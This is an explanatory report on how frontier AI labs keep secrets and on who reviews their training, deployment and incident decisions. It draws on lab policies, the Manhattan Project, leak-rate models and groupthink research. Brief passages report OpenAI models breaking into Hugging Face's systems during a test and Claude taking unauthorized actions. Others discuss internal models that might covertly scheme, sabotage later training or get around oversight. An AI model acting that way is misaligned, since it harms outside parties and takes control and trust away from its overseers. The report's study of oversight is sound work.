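# Secrecy and scrutiny in the most consequential decisions of frontier AI labs

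## Which decisions are at stake, and who in a lab takes part in them?

Frontier AI labs train the most capable general-purpose AI models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. A few people in each lab decide which models to train, when to release them and how to respond when something goes wrong, and outsiders usually find out afterwards. In November 2026, for instance, Anthropic delayed the pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the delay public on 30 November in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), the delay was to allow time to improve security.

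The labs have a sound reason to limit who takes part in these decisions. A trained model is a file that a thief can copy, and the methods behind it are valuable to competitors and foreign governments. But people whom a lab excludes from a decision cannot point out mistakes in it. Experiments on groups, the history of secret government programmes and the labs' own conduct all provide evidence on how much this harms decisions in practice.

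### Training, deployment and security incidents

A training run is the computation that turns data into a model, often over months and on many thousands of chips. Labs decide whether to start one and whether to continue if tests along the way turn up something worrying. They keep the methods, the data, and the model's size and cost secret, and often the fact that a run is under way. Quartz (2026) quoted Anthropic as saying that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos".

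Labs usually have time to deliberate before starting a training run, because a delay from November to January does no harm in itself; the pressure to hurry comes from rivals. A lab can also pause a run and resume it later from a saved copy, though this costs money and loses the lab some of its lead. In 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after several of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during an internal test. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic also paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks that year, after two incidents of its own. The decision to train a model becomes harder to reverse once the partly trained model is capable enough to do harm or to be worth stealing.

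Deployment means putting a model to use, most visibly through public release. The lab keeps the model and its test results private before launch, and may still withhold details of dangerous capabilities and weaknesses in the safeguards afterward. The people deciding typically have weeks before the launch date. Under a 2026 US executive order, a developer may choose to give federal agencies confidential access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it (Internet Governance Project, 2026). A company that runs the model on its own computers can withdraw it within hours, though it can't undo harm already done, while a company that publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can't recall the copies.

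Internal deployment attracts less notice. In the Apollo Research report *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) defined it as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization" and argued that it deserves at least as much scrutiny as public release. A lab has its strongest model internally first, and the model's most valuable use there is AI research, because researchers are the lab's scarcest labour. Faster research gives the lab a lead, which lets it speed up further, so it has a motive to keep its best model internal and secret. Such a model may also have fewer safeguards and wider permissions than a product. If it were "scheming", by which they mean covertly pursuing goals that its makers did not intend, it could interfere with the training of later models before anyone outside the lab knew it existed.

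In 2025 Stix and colleagues found hardly any governance of internal deployment, though they conceded that no public evidence showed whether labs were careful with the models they deployed internally. They proposed that every lab have a team to monitor internal use and a board to supervise decisions about it. Some evidence has since come from Anthropic, which admitted, in a statement quoted by Gizmodo, that its older access controls and monitoring were not designed for the scale its internal use of autonomous agents had reached.

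The rules now partly cover internal deployment. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publishing a risk analysis within 30 days of determining that an internally deployed model poses significantly greater risks, of certain kinds, than the models it has already analysed in public. Anthropic still makes that determination itself, and the analysis can come after the model is in use. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the company's review before internal deployment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers internal use only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight mechanisms. A lab can switch off an internal model in minutes, but the code the model wrote and the research it shaped remain in the company's systems.

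Security incidents leave the least time for decisions. An incident may be a theft, an intrusion or a model acting outside the limits its operators set, and the lab makes its first choices within hours or days. The lab keeps the exploited weakness secret because others could use it until it is fixed, and often also withholds the identity of whoever suffered the breach. Under OpenAI's framework, staff first judge whether an event counts as a safety incident and how severe it is, and notify the internal teams concerned. Response teams then look for the cause and extent of the damage and contain it. The company also determines whether the law requires it to notify an authority. A retrospective, in which people would assess the response itself, follows only "if needed". Little here can be reversed, since nobody can retrieve stolen weights, and a victim who learns of a breach three months late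 cannot recover that time.

### Who decides, who can block and who advises

Most large developers have published a framework for these decisions. METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, counted twelve companies with such a policy in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine had set conditions under which they would halt deployment, and eight had set conditions for halting development. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had done both. The conditions matter less than they may appear to, because most of the people who judge whether a model meets them work for the company.

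At OpenAI, these decisions start with the Safety Advisory Group, whose members come from several departments. OpenAI (2025) described the group's task as evaluating levels of risk, thresholds and countermeasures. The group approves threat models, which are written accounts of how a model could cause severe harm, but it only makes recommendations on deployment. Under the April 2025 version of the company's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. In December 2025, OpenAI also announced a Frontier Risk Council of outside security practitioners, which Coulton (2025) reported was an advisory group.

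The Safety and Security Committee, whose members are directors, is the body that can stop OpenAI's executives. When it started in 2024, it could only make recommendations. Within months, OpenAI put it under independent directors, with Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University as chair, and gave it authority to supervise safety evaluations and delay launches, as Fortune (2024) reported. It is now part of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which alone appoints the operating company's directors. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, the committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and the company must consider only its mission in safety and security decisions.

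The committee's veto is strong on paper, but using it depends on finding out in time that there is something to veto. Nathan Calvin of the policy nonprofit Encode, a sharp critic of the company, told Fortune (2025) that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire its own staff. The committee gained technical knowledge in September 2026 when Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had advised the US government, joined it. But some of the same people sit on the boards of both the nonprofit and the company it oversees. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that Christiano joined both boards, and Bret Taylor chairs both, according to the OpenAI Foundation.

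At Anthropic, two people ordinarily decide whether development and deployment go ahead. They are the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member responsible for carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Every three to six months, staff draft a Risk Report, collect internal criticism of it and send both to these two, who also decide whether the assessment is adequate. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the report, the criticism and the decision afterwards.

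The one exception is when the case for going ahead rests largely on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already create. The board and the Trust must then both approve the report. This is a strength of the design, because a company under competitive pressure would find that argument the most tempting. But Anthropic's own staff draft the report, and if they presented the risk as low in absolute terms, only the chief executive and the officer would need to approve it.

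The Trust's other powers are indirect. It elects directors, can demand an outside review of a Risk Report and must agree to the choice of reviewers. It has five trustees, whom Anthropic has tried to insulate from any financial interest in the company. In October 2026, before Anthropic's shares went on sale to the public, loops (2026) reported in the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the Trust elected four of seven directors, but that one of those four seats was vacant and the chief executive broke ties. If the Trust's three directors had voted against the other three, the chief executive would therefore have decided the outcome, even on a decision of his own, although a marginal-risk case would still have required the Trust's separate consent. The plan for the share sale gave the seven founders 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, according to Popular AI (2026).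 Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the filing to mean that founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

Google DeepMind has disclosed less about who takes part in these decisions and more about the thresholds. METR's comparison covers version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which defines "critical capability levels", the points at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the lab adds protections. The February 2025 version named three councils that might review and approve the response when a model comes near such a level: the lab's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. Councils that can approve a response can also refuse it, but all three are internal, and Google DeepMind, as part of Alphabet, has no separate trust or nonprofit above it.

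### Compartmentalization inside the lab

Members of these bodies may not see all the relevant facts, because labs also divide information among their own staff. This practice, called compartmentalization, follows the need-to-know rule, under which each person sees only the information their task requires. Even a senior, trusted employee may therefore have no right to see information outside their task.

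OpenAI's version is called "information tenting". The Financial Times reported on it in July 2025, citing unnamed people close to the company, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) summarised the story. Only employees whom OpenAI had "read in" to a project could see its code and data. McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* reports that during work on o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, staff could discuss the project in shared office space only if they were cleared for it. OpenAI began tightening security in the summer of 2024 and sped up after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that OpenAI suspected had learned from its own. OpenAI denied that any specific incident prompted the measures, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*.

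"It got very tight – you either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times, adding that OpenAI had later begun to give people access to the particular information they needed. The complaint was about friction between teams and slower work, and it does not show that OpenAI made a worse decision about o1. But an all-or-nothing rule could lead to worse decisions, because a colleague who knows why a similar test failed last year may be excluded and not realize that anyone needs to know. Those who are included have the full picture, but they have also spent months on the project and want it to succeed.

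Anthropic has moved in the same direction with its risk reporting. Until July 2026, it promised in its policy to give the complete Risk Report to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises the complete report to at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted copy to everyone else. Anthropic explained that some information is material to assessing risk but sensitive enough to merit "greater internal compartmentalization", especially as the company grows. Two hundred readers are still many more than the handful who decide, but by the company's account, the passages withheld from other employees could change a reader's assessment of the risk.

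### What makes a decision good

A high-quality decision, as the term is used here, is one made by a good process, in which the deciders compared real alternatives, heard the evidence against the option they favoured and tested the assumptions behind it. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reported that Amodei called the six-week delay of November 2026 "very substantial". To judge the quality of that decision, one would want to know whether anyone had argued for twelve weeks, or for no delay, and where the estimate of the time needed for the security work came from. The rise in Anthropic's shares on the news, reported by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, does not help with either question.

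When the feared event is rare, outcomes are poor evidence of how carefully a decision was made. Suppose that a release has a 5% chance of causing serious harm after a careless review and a 1% chance after a careful one. A release that goes well is then only 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, times as likely under careful review. If the releases are independent and the lab is either consistently careful or consistently careless, an observer who began at even odds would put the probability that it is careful at about 60% after ten good releases. One disaster would be stronger evidence, five to one in favour of carelessness, but it would come only after the harm was done, and it could also happen to a careful lab. Some outcomes, such as an undetected theft, are never recorded.

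Compliance with a procedure is easier to observe, but it doesn't guarantee quality either. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year of whether it kept its main procedural commitments, and its policy limits this review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A lab could pass such a review by sending every report to the right people on time, even if none of them had raised a doubt. This could happen in a cohesive group, where the wish for agreement can suppress criticism, a tendency the psychologist Irving Janis called groupthink.

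A few of the labs' commitments come closer to the substance of the decisions. OpenAI commits to recording its reasons for accepting a risk and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold, which gives a later reader something specific to check. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that, during its security work in 2026, Anthropic required each reassigned team to meet set criteria before returning to its earlier tasks. Anthropic also promises to explain how it made decisions about internal deployments that occurred between two Risk Reports, and whether those decisions still seem reasonable given what has emerged since. Anthropic writes that review itself, and outsiders can check it against the underlying record only with the kind of access that labs have begun to give embedded assessors, who are outside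 evaluators working within the company.

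## What does a lab need to keep secret, and do small circles keep it?

A lab can keep most of its secrets and still tell outsiders what it decided and why, although labs defend closed decisions as a way of protecting secrets. For example, Amodei could announce Anthropic's delay without revealing any weights or training methods. How much of a decision has to stay closed depends on what the lab is hiding.

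### Six things a lab may hide

| What a lab hides | From whom | For how long | Must it hide the decision and the reasons too? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Thieves, foreign governments, rivals | As long as the model is worth copying or could do harm | No |
| Algorithms and training methods | Rivals, foreign governments | Until others work them out | Sometimes the reasons |
| Unpatched vulnerabilities | Attackers | Until the fix is in place | Only the technical details, and only until then |
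| Details of dangerous capabilities | People who would misuse them | Possibly for good | Only the details |
| Plans, such as launch dates | Rivals, investors | Until the lab acts on them | Yes, until then |
| Embarrassing facts | The public, regulators, customers, sometimes the lab's own board | No natural end | Usually, because the decision is often what embarrasses |

Training methods are harder to protect than other technical secrets when a lab explains its decisions publicly. Suppose a lab pauses a training run because a new method makes the model's reasoning harder to monitor. If it published that reason, rivals would learn that the method exists and is promising enough to try. The lab could still give the reason to a cleared reviewer, meaning someone outside the deciding group who receives secret material under a duty of confidentiality to check it. Dangerous capabilities are easier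 to discuss publicly. A lab can say that its model helped testers with a step in making a pathogen, and that it added safeguards for that reason, without revealing the step.

When a lab hides embarrassing facts, it often hides them from the people who could correct the mistake. These facts also tend to appear in the same documents as legitimate secrets. An incident report might describe an unfixed weakness, name the affected customer and record that a manager dismissed an early warning. If the lab withholds the whole report on security grounds, it also hides the manager's dismissal of the warning.

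### Need-to-know in the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, applied need-to-know rules to a workforce that peaked at nearly 130,000 people. In March 1942 President Franklin Roosevelt asked for "absolute secrecy". Officials came to read this as an order to hide even the existence of a secret project, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein in *Documents from Restricted Data*.

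General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer in charge, turned the order into rules. According to the Nuclear Museum, nobody could travel between sites without his permission. Workers also learned only what their jobs required, and could discuss those jobs only with designated supervisors. The plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, enriched uranium, raising its share of uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs. In the Nuclear Museum's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.’s Interview* (2006), a chemist who worked there recalled that staff had to call uranium "Tuballoy", under threat of imprisonment.

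The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* lists the official aims of the secrecy as keeping the Axis powers ignorant, avoiding spurring on a German bomb and preserving surprise. But the project's leaders also hid it from Congress. Wellerstein explains that Germany probably could not have stopped the work by learning about it, but Congress could have by cutting the money or forcing a public debate. In February 1945 Representative Albert Engel threatened to strike down the budget and air his concerns in public unless the War Department told him the secret. Secretary of War Henry Stimson refused, and Engel eventually gave way.

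The project leaked constantly in small ways, but the bombing of Hiroshima still came as a surprise. FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) takes its count of leak investigations from the project's own declassified history. Investigators found carelessness or ignorance in most cases, according to the National Counterintelligence Center. Early in 1945, seven visiting Indian scientists asked to tour the enrichment plant in Tennessee. When Groves's security staff looked for the leak, the visitors said they had deduced the project's purpose, as any technical person might have.

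The secrecy failed against the Soviet Union because people inside the circle spied for it. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British mission at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, passed on detailed information about its design. Theodore Hall, the youngest scientist there, supplied data on implosion, the method of compressing a plutonium core with explosives. According to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, Hall's material supplemented and confirmed what Fuchs had sent, and neither man knew of the other. A third spy, the Army machinist David Greenglass, sent sketches of the moulds for the explosive charges through a ring run by his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg. Aftergood (2014), in *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, quotes a page of the internal history, written in 1944, in which the officials in charge, unaware of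 the spying, concluded that prompt action had prevented any substantial loss.

Los Alamos was more open inside its fence than the other sites. In June 1943 its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, let people see any written material that would help them work more effectively or keep the secret more easily. He set no rules for conversation and only urged people to think before they spoke. The laboratory also held a weekly technical colloquium. Groves complained that it covered too much of the project, Oppenheimer answered that it was good for morale, and they agreed to admit scientists but not technicians. Groves still forbade discussion of Oak Ridge's engineering details and of production schedules, although the Department of Energy calls this information vital to Los Alamos.

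Fuchs and Hall were scientists and could attend the colloquium, but Fuchs worked on implosion himself, so a strict need-to-know rule would still have given him the core of what he passed on. Greenglass, a rough comparison, was a machinist and could not attend, yet he still passed on sketches from his own bench, though they were cruder than Fuchs's reports. Compartmentalization seems to have limited what each spy could give without keeping spies out.

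Groves also chose members of the inner circle for their usefulness, sometimes over the objections of his security officers. In June 1943 Boris Pash, a counterintelligence chief on the West Coast, reported that Oppenheimer might still have ties to the Communist Party. Pash offered three options, including replacing Oppenheimer as soon as possible, and recommended a stern warning and bodyguards who would also watch him. The next month Groves ordered Oppenheimer's clearance, calling him "absolutely essential to the project". The decision looks sound in hindsight, but it illustrates a weakness of small circles. Their members are largely people who are hard to replace, and those are the people for whom leaders have the strongest motive to waive checks.

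The rules protected documents less well than conversations. Night patrols at Los Alamos picked up about thirty unsecured documents a week. In *Los Alamos From Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman recalled that the laboratory at first kept its secrets in wooden cabinets with ordinary padlocks, and that anyone could tip a cabinet back and pull papers out through the bottom. After the war he opened a colleague's nine cabinets, which held copies of every document in the laboratory's library, by guessing that their shared combination came from the mathematical constant *e*. A lab whose most valuable secret is a file should worry about poor document security at least as much as about how many people know of a decision.

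### What happened at Oak Ridge

The Manhattan Project's need-to-know rules did their clearest harm at Oak Ridge, where they nearly caused deaths. Chemists there dissolved, moved and stored uranium between the several stages of its purification. If too much enriched uranium collects in one place, a chain reaction starts. This can give everyone nearby a fatal dose of radiation, though it does not level a city.

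In Feynman's account, the problem was discovered by accident. Oak Ridge could not get its measurements of uranium-235 right, even with written instructions from Los Alamos, so the physicist Emilio Segrè said he would have to go and look. The Army objected that its policy was to keep all the Los Alamos information in one place, but Segrè insisted. While walking through the plant, he saw workers wheeling a large container of uranium nitrate solution. He asked whether they would handle the purified material the same way, and they said they would. He then asked whether it would explode, which had not occurred to them.

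The Army had considered the danger. It knew roughly how much uranium a bomb required and reasoned that the plant would never hold that much purified material. But its officers did not know that water slows neutrons and that slow neutrons split uranium-235 far more readily. In solution, a small fraction of the bomb quantity is enough to start a reaction. Feynman first put that fraction at a tenth, then corrected it to a hundredth.

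Oppenheimer had Segrè survey the whole plant while two groups at Los Alamos calculated how much material could safely come together, one group for solutions and Feynman's for dry powder. Feynman then took the results to Oak Ridge and found the situation worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed a large stack of boxes in one room but missed another stack on the other side of the wall. The simple remedies were to add cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions and to space the boxes out.

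The colonel in charge wanted Feynman to hand over the rules without explaining the physics. Feynman replied that people could not follow such rules unless they understood them. He added, as Oppenheimer had told him to, that Los Alamos could not otherwise accept responsibility for the plant's safety. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed. Once the Oak Ridge engineers knew about neutrons, they set up groups to do their own calculations and began to redesign the plant. This helped much more than the rules alone would have, because the engineers could now deal with hazards that no visitor had seen.

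Segrè (1993), in *A Mind Always in Motion*, gives a different version of how it began. He writes that Oppenheimer sent him to Oak Ridge at once with his colleague Richard Dodson because nobody had checked whether the process might accumulate a dangerous quantity. He mentions neither the failed measurements nor an Army refusal. Segrè and Feynman both gave their accounts decades later, and Feynman heard about the first visit second-hand. They agree on the main points. Segrè also found places that were "outright dangerous", and he says the local chemists had not considered the risk because of compartmentalization. He had orders not to reveal secret information but decided it was better to stretch them than to have a nuclear disaster.

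A need-to-know rule depends on someone judging correctly who needs a fact, which requires understanding what the fact is for. At Oak Ridge, the officers who made this judgement did not know about slow neutrons, and the physicists who did had never seen how the plant stored its solutions. Neither group could have asked the other the right question except by luck or because someone insisted on a visit.

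Feynman also describes a slower kind of harm from secrecy. The Army had assigned technically gifted young recruits to run the calculating machines at Los Alamos without telling them what the numbers were for. They completed three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got special permission for Feynman to explain the work, they completed nine problems in three months, inventing better methods and working nights without supervision. Not all of that ninefold gain came from the explanation. Feynman had also just replaced a supervisor who had become absorbed in playing with the machines, and the group learned to run several problems at once. But the recruits found many of the improvements themselves, and they could hardly have done so without knowing what the numbers were for.

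### Spies in small circles, leakers with broad access

Later American cases suggest that a smaller circle protects better against leaks to the public than against espionage. Aldrich Ames, who worked on Soviet counterintelligence at the CIA, sold the identities of the agency's Soviet sources to Moscow from 1985 until his arrest in 1994. Robert Hanssen of the FBI spied for Moscow, with interruptions, from 1979 to 2001. Both men's jobs gave them access to closely guarded secrets, and both had passed the required checks.

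Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden, by contrast, had broad access. Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied hundreds of thousands of documents from government networks and gave them to WikiLeaks in 2010. Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists a large collection of its files in 2013. A stricter need-to-know rule would probably have reduced what Manning could take, since an analyst in Baghdad had little need for diplomatic cables about other continents. It would have limited Ames less, because much of what he sold came from his own work.

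Four famous cases are too few to give a rate, and they are a biased sample. Leakers who want publicity are certain to enter the record, but spies enter it only if they are caught, so the record, if anything, understates espionage from within small circles. The two kinds of breach also differ in who learns the secret. After Snowden's leak, legislators, judges and the public could all examine the NSA's conduct, whereas Ames's buyers had every reason to keep quiet. A spy in a closed group can therefore reveal its plans to a foreign government while no outsider at home knows enough to criticise them.

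Very few employees need permission to copy the model weights, and a lab can restrict that permission tightly while telling many more people what it plans to do and why.

### How the risk grows with the number of insiders

The usual case for a small circle is that every additional person is another potential leak. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, put this into a formula in order to test claims such as that NASA faked the Moon landings. He assumed that each of *N* insiders has the same small probability *p* of exposing the secret in a year, by intention or accident, that they do so independently of each other, and that one leak is enough. The probability that nobody leaks in a year is then (1 − *p*)^*N*, and the probability of at least one leak is

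φ = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Grimes treated φ as a steady rate of failure, which makes the probability that the secret is out after *t* years

*L* = 1 − e^(−φ*t*).

Grimes estimated *p* from three secrets that did come out, assuming that the chance of failure had reached at least one half by the time each was exposed. The NSA's PRISM surveillance programme, with up to 30,000 insiders and six years of secrecy, gave a rate of about 4 leaks per million people per year. The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left black men with syphilis untreated after a cure existed, gave nearly the same rate from 6,700 insiders and 25 years. A scandal over faulty forensic science at the FBI, with 500 insiders and six years, gave about 245 per million. Grimes deliberately counted too many insiders, such as the entire staff of the NSA, to keep the estimates low. He calculated that, at the lowest rate, about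 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with a 5% risk of exposure, or about 1,250 for ten years.

The paper contained an error, which a reader pointed out within three days. Grimes had also modelled groups that shrink as members die, and for these he applied the rate at the end of the period to the whole period. His curves for the cumulative chance of exposure rose and then fell, as though a secret that was out could become secret again. nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, compared this to dead patients coming back to life. In Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, the product φ*t* gives way to the sum of the changing rate over time:

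*L* = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ φ(*s*) d*s*).

His conclusions rested on the results for groups of constant size, which did not change. Another reader objected that nobody can derive a general leak rate from three cases when one estimate is more than fifty times the other two. The journal's handling editor replied that three estimates were better than none. That is a fair reason to publish them, but it doesn't make any of them usable as a forecast for an AI lab. The sample also excludes secrets that never came out, which pushes the estimates up.

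The formula is more useful for seeing how risk changes with group size. At an illustrative rate of 0.0002 leaks per person per year, the chance of at least one leak within a year, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, is about 63% for 5,000 people and about 1% for 50. Adding a 51st person to the smaller group raises its chance by about 0.02 percentage points. (Grimes's formula gives 47% for the 5,000 because he converts the yearly probability into a rate a second time; for 50 people the two methods agree.) At the rate he estimated from PRISM, the 5,000 would have a 2% chance of a leak in a year.

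On these numbers, telling 50 people instead of 5,000 greatly reduces the risk of a leak, but refusing to tell one more reviewer barely changes it. If a leak would do as much harm as an uncaught mistake, the 51st person would need to catch only one mistake in roughly 5,000 years of work to justify the risk. Leaking the weights of a dangerous model might be far worse than most mistakes, but someone reviewing a decision rarely needs a copy of the weights.

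Real insiders are not equally likely to leak, and their leaks are not independent. An outside reviewer with weak computer security might be ten times as likely to leak as an employee, and would then add 0.2 points. Colleagues who share a grievance may leak together, and one compromised network can expose them all at once. Most importantly, a foreign intelligence service will look for the person who knows most and is easiest to recruit, so a lab's risk from espionage depends more on its most vulnerable well-informed insider than on the number of insiders. This is a reason to choose and protect reviewers carefully rather than to have none.

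Some leaks are useful because they correct errors that secrecy had protected. Peter Buxtun exposed the Tuskegee study, which should have ended decades earlier. Frederic Whitehurst of the FBI wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors about bad forensic work before he made the problem public.

### Kokotajlo's case against training AGI in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the most direct argument against closed development in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). By AGI he means a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task, and he thinks there is a good chance that a company will train one before 2030. He guessed that labs typically had a new frontier capability for three to nine months before announcing it. He expects leaders to lengthen that gap as the systems improve, because they will fear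 public backlash, faster rivals and a government shutdown. He also expects that fewer people will have to know about the work once AI does the research.

A few dozen people would then have to find out whether the system was trustworthy. An equally small group of company leaders and US executive branch officials would read their reports and decide which worries to dismiss. Kokotajlo divides alignment failures (cases where a system's goals differ from the intended ones) into those that lead the system to hide the problem and those that don't. A lab can find and fix the latter as it goes along. But a single failure that the system hides could be catastrophic if the system is more capable than its makers and has wide permissions, and he expects hurried, largely automated development to produce several. He therefore thinks the most likely result is a misaligned system that the small group believes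 to be aligned. Even if the group succeeded, it would hold unprecedented power over everyone else.

Kokotajlo used to favour secrecy because he thought openness would intensify the race. He changed his mind because he came to think rivals were already racing about as hard as they could and the Chinese government would find out anyway. He cites the Manhattan Project as a precedent, since Stalin learned of it even though it was kept secret from Congress.

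Kokotajlo proposes keeping the weights and code secret while telling the public what the best internal systems can do and publishing the safety case, the company's written argument that it is not endangering people. Employees could criticise the safety case publicly without prior approval. At least ten thousand outside researchers would get monitored access to every model in internal use, through an interface that does not expose the weights. Kokotajlo concedes that bad actors would learn some things sooner and that the same few people would still make the decisions, but he expects ten to a thousand times as much brainpower to go into checking the safety case and the models. He says he is less confident in these measures than in his diagnosis of the problem.

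The US government once divided a secret in a similar way. Days before Hiroshima, officials were still debating whether to publish the Smyth Report, a technical and administrative history of the bomb project, and the British delegation strongly resisted. President Truman approved publication after both bombings, and the report came out in August 1945. That November, a committee of the project's scientists drew up declassification rules. By Wellerstein's account, these rules recognised degrees of danger, whereas under the wartime system information was either secret or not secret.

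Readers who replied to *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* on the forum LessWrong were most concerned about rival companies. One reader argued that even if China's spies already know everything, American companies probably do not spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on Los Alamos. Test scores, model access and talkative employees would show competitors which research directions work and help them raise money. Competitors could also use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. This objection is partly about theft, since a rival can copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. The same reader asked about misuse by the ten thousand researchers, and later accepted that tight usage limits, AI monitoring and human audits of about one transcript in a thousand could control it.

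Readers who replied disagreed about what a closer race between companies would do. A company with a comfortable lead might use more of it to work on safety, so disclosure that helps its rivals catch up would do harm. Disclosure might also put the more careful companies at a disadvantage, if those that guard their secrets best also spend the most on safety. But another reader suggested that investors and people in the industry already know roughly what is happening. The outsiders who could press for a wider response do not, and without credible sources they can dismiss it all as hype. Others doubted that openness would spread power, since whoever sets the system's goals would still hold it.

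The Manhattan Project precedent supports Kokotajlo only in part. It shows that a foreign government can know more than a legislature, and that secrecy can mainly hinder domestic oversight. But the Soviet Union had to recruit people like Fuchs to get the bomb's design, which openness about the project's existence and risks would not have revealed. How much openness helps a competitor therefore depends largely on which of his measures a lab adopts. Publishing a safety case and a list of test results gives a competitor some idea of where to look, while ten thousand accounts on an unreleased model also give it something to copy from. Nobody in the exchange had an estimate of how much time that copying would save.

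## How does a small, closed group misjudge, and when does privacy help it?

Kokotajlo expects a small group of insiders to convince itself that a dangerous system is safe. Psychologists have studied this kind of mistake since the early 1970s, when Irving Janis published his theory of groupthink. Later research supports only parts of that theory, but it has also found weaknesses of closed groups that Janis did not describe. There is also evidence that privacy can help a group, because people argue more freely when outsiders cannot hear them.

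### Janis's theory of groupthink

Janis compared four American foreign policy decisions that ended badly, among them the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba and the escalation of the Vietnam War, with two that went well, the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis. From these cases he inferred that a group's circumstances can produce symptoms in its discussions, which then lead to a poor decision.

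*Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research* (Turner and Pratkanis, 1998) lists the circumstances that lead to groupthink: high cohesion, insulation from experts, limited search for information, a directive leader, and stress combined with little hope of finding a better option than the leader's. Janis later added a shared ideology.

He argued that under these conditions, members seek agreement for its own sake. They believe the group is invulnerable and morally right, explain away warnings, and hold crude views of their opponents. They keep doubts to themselves, put pressure on dissenters, and take silence for consent. Some become "mindguards", who shield the group from unwelcome information. The group then considers few options, looks mainly at evidence for the one it prefers, and neglects that option's risks.

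A lab's closed group meets some of these conditions by design. Need-to-know rules insulate it. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive makes or shares in the final decision, and may already favour a launch date.

### Which parts survived testing

In 1979 the psychologist Philip Tetlock analysed public statements by the leaders in Janis's cases. Leaders in the groupthink cases spoke more simplistically about the issues and more favourably about their own side, as the theory predicts, but they were no harsher about their opponents. But public statements are weak evidence of private thinking, since a leader who understands a problem well may still simplify it for an audience.

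In 1987, Gregory Herek, Janis and Paul Huth tested whether flawed decision procedures lead to worse outcomes. They scored 19 international crises between 1947 and 1973 for seven defects in how US presidents and their advisers reached decisions, and separately for how the crises turned out. Crises with more defects ended worse for US interests and did more to increase international conflict, according to *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998), a review of groupthink research. In 1989, the political scientist David Welch re-examined the Cuban missile crisis, which the study had treated as well handled, and found more defects. Herek and colleagues replied that his reassessment contained major errors. Scholars disagree about the procedure even in this well-documented crisis, so the scores for the other 18 are uncertain too. The correlation could also arise because especially hard crises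 produce both a hurried process and a bad result.

In 1992, Tetlock and colleagues used historians' accounts to score the group dynamics in ten cases. They agreed with Janis about his original seven cases. They also classed the British cabinet's appeasement of Nazi Germany as groupthink, but not President Carter's attempt to rescue the American hostages in Iran, which Janis had thought a likely example. Historians know how a decision turned out when they describe it, so this method may exaggerate the faults of groups that failed.

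Experiments avoid that problem, but only a few exist. Esser found eleven laboratory studies, whose results match those of the historical work on some of Janis's conditions.

| Condition | Historical cases | Laboratory groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | Weak link or none | Weak and contradictory effects |
| Insulation from outsiders | One of the best predictors | One study, with mixed results |
| Leader who promotes a preferred option | One of the best predictors | Fairly consistent support |
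| No methodical procedure | Strong link, when combined with other faults of structure | Some support |
| Stress or threat | Weak link | Few studies, mixed results |

The findings on leaders are the most useful for a lab. In a 1977 experiment by Matie Flowers, groups played school administrators deciding what to do about an ageing teacher who could no longer keep order. Groups whose leader had been trained to be directive proposed fewer solutions and used less of the available information. Carrie Leana found in 1985 that when a leader announced a solution early, the group tended to adopt it, but its members privately agreed with the decision less than members of other groups agreed with theirs. Several people in a chief executive's office may therefore disagree with a decision that appears unanimous.

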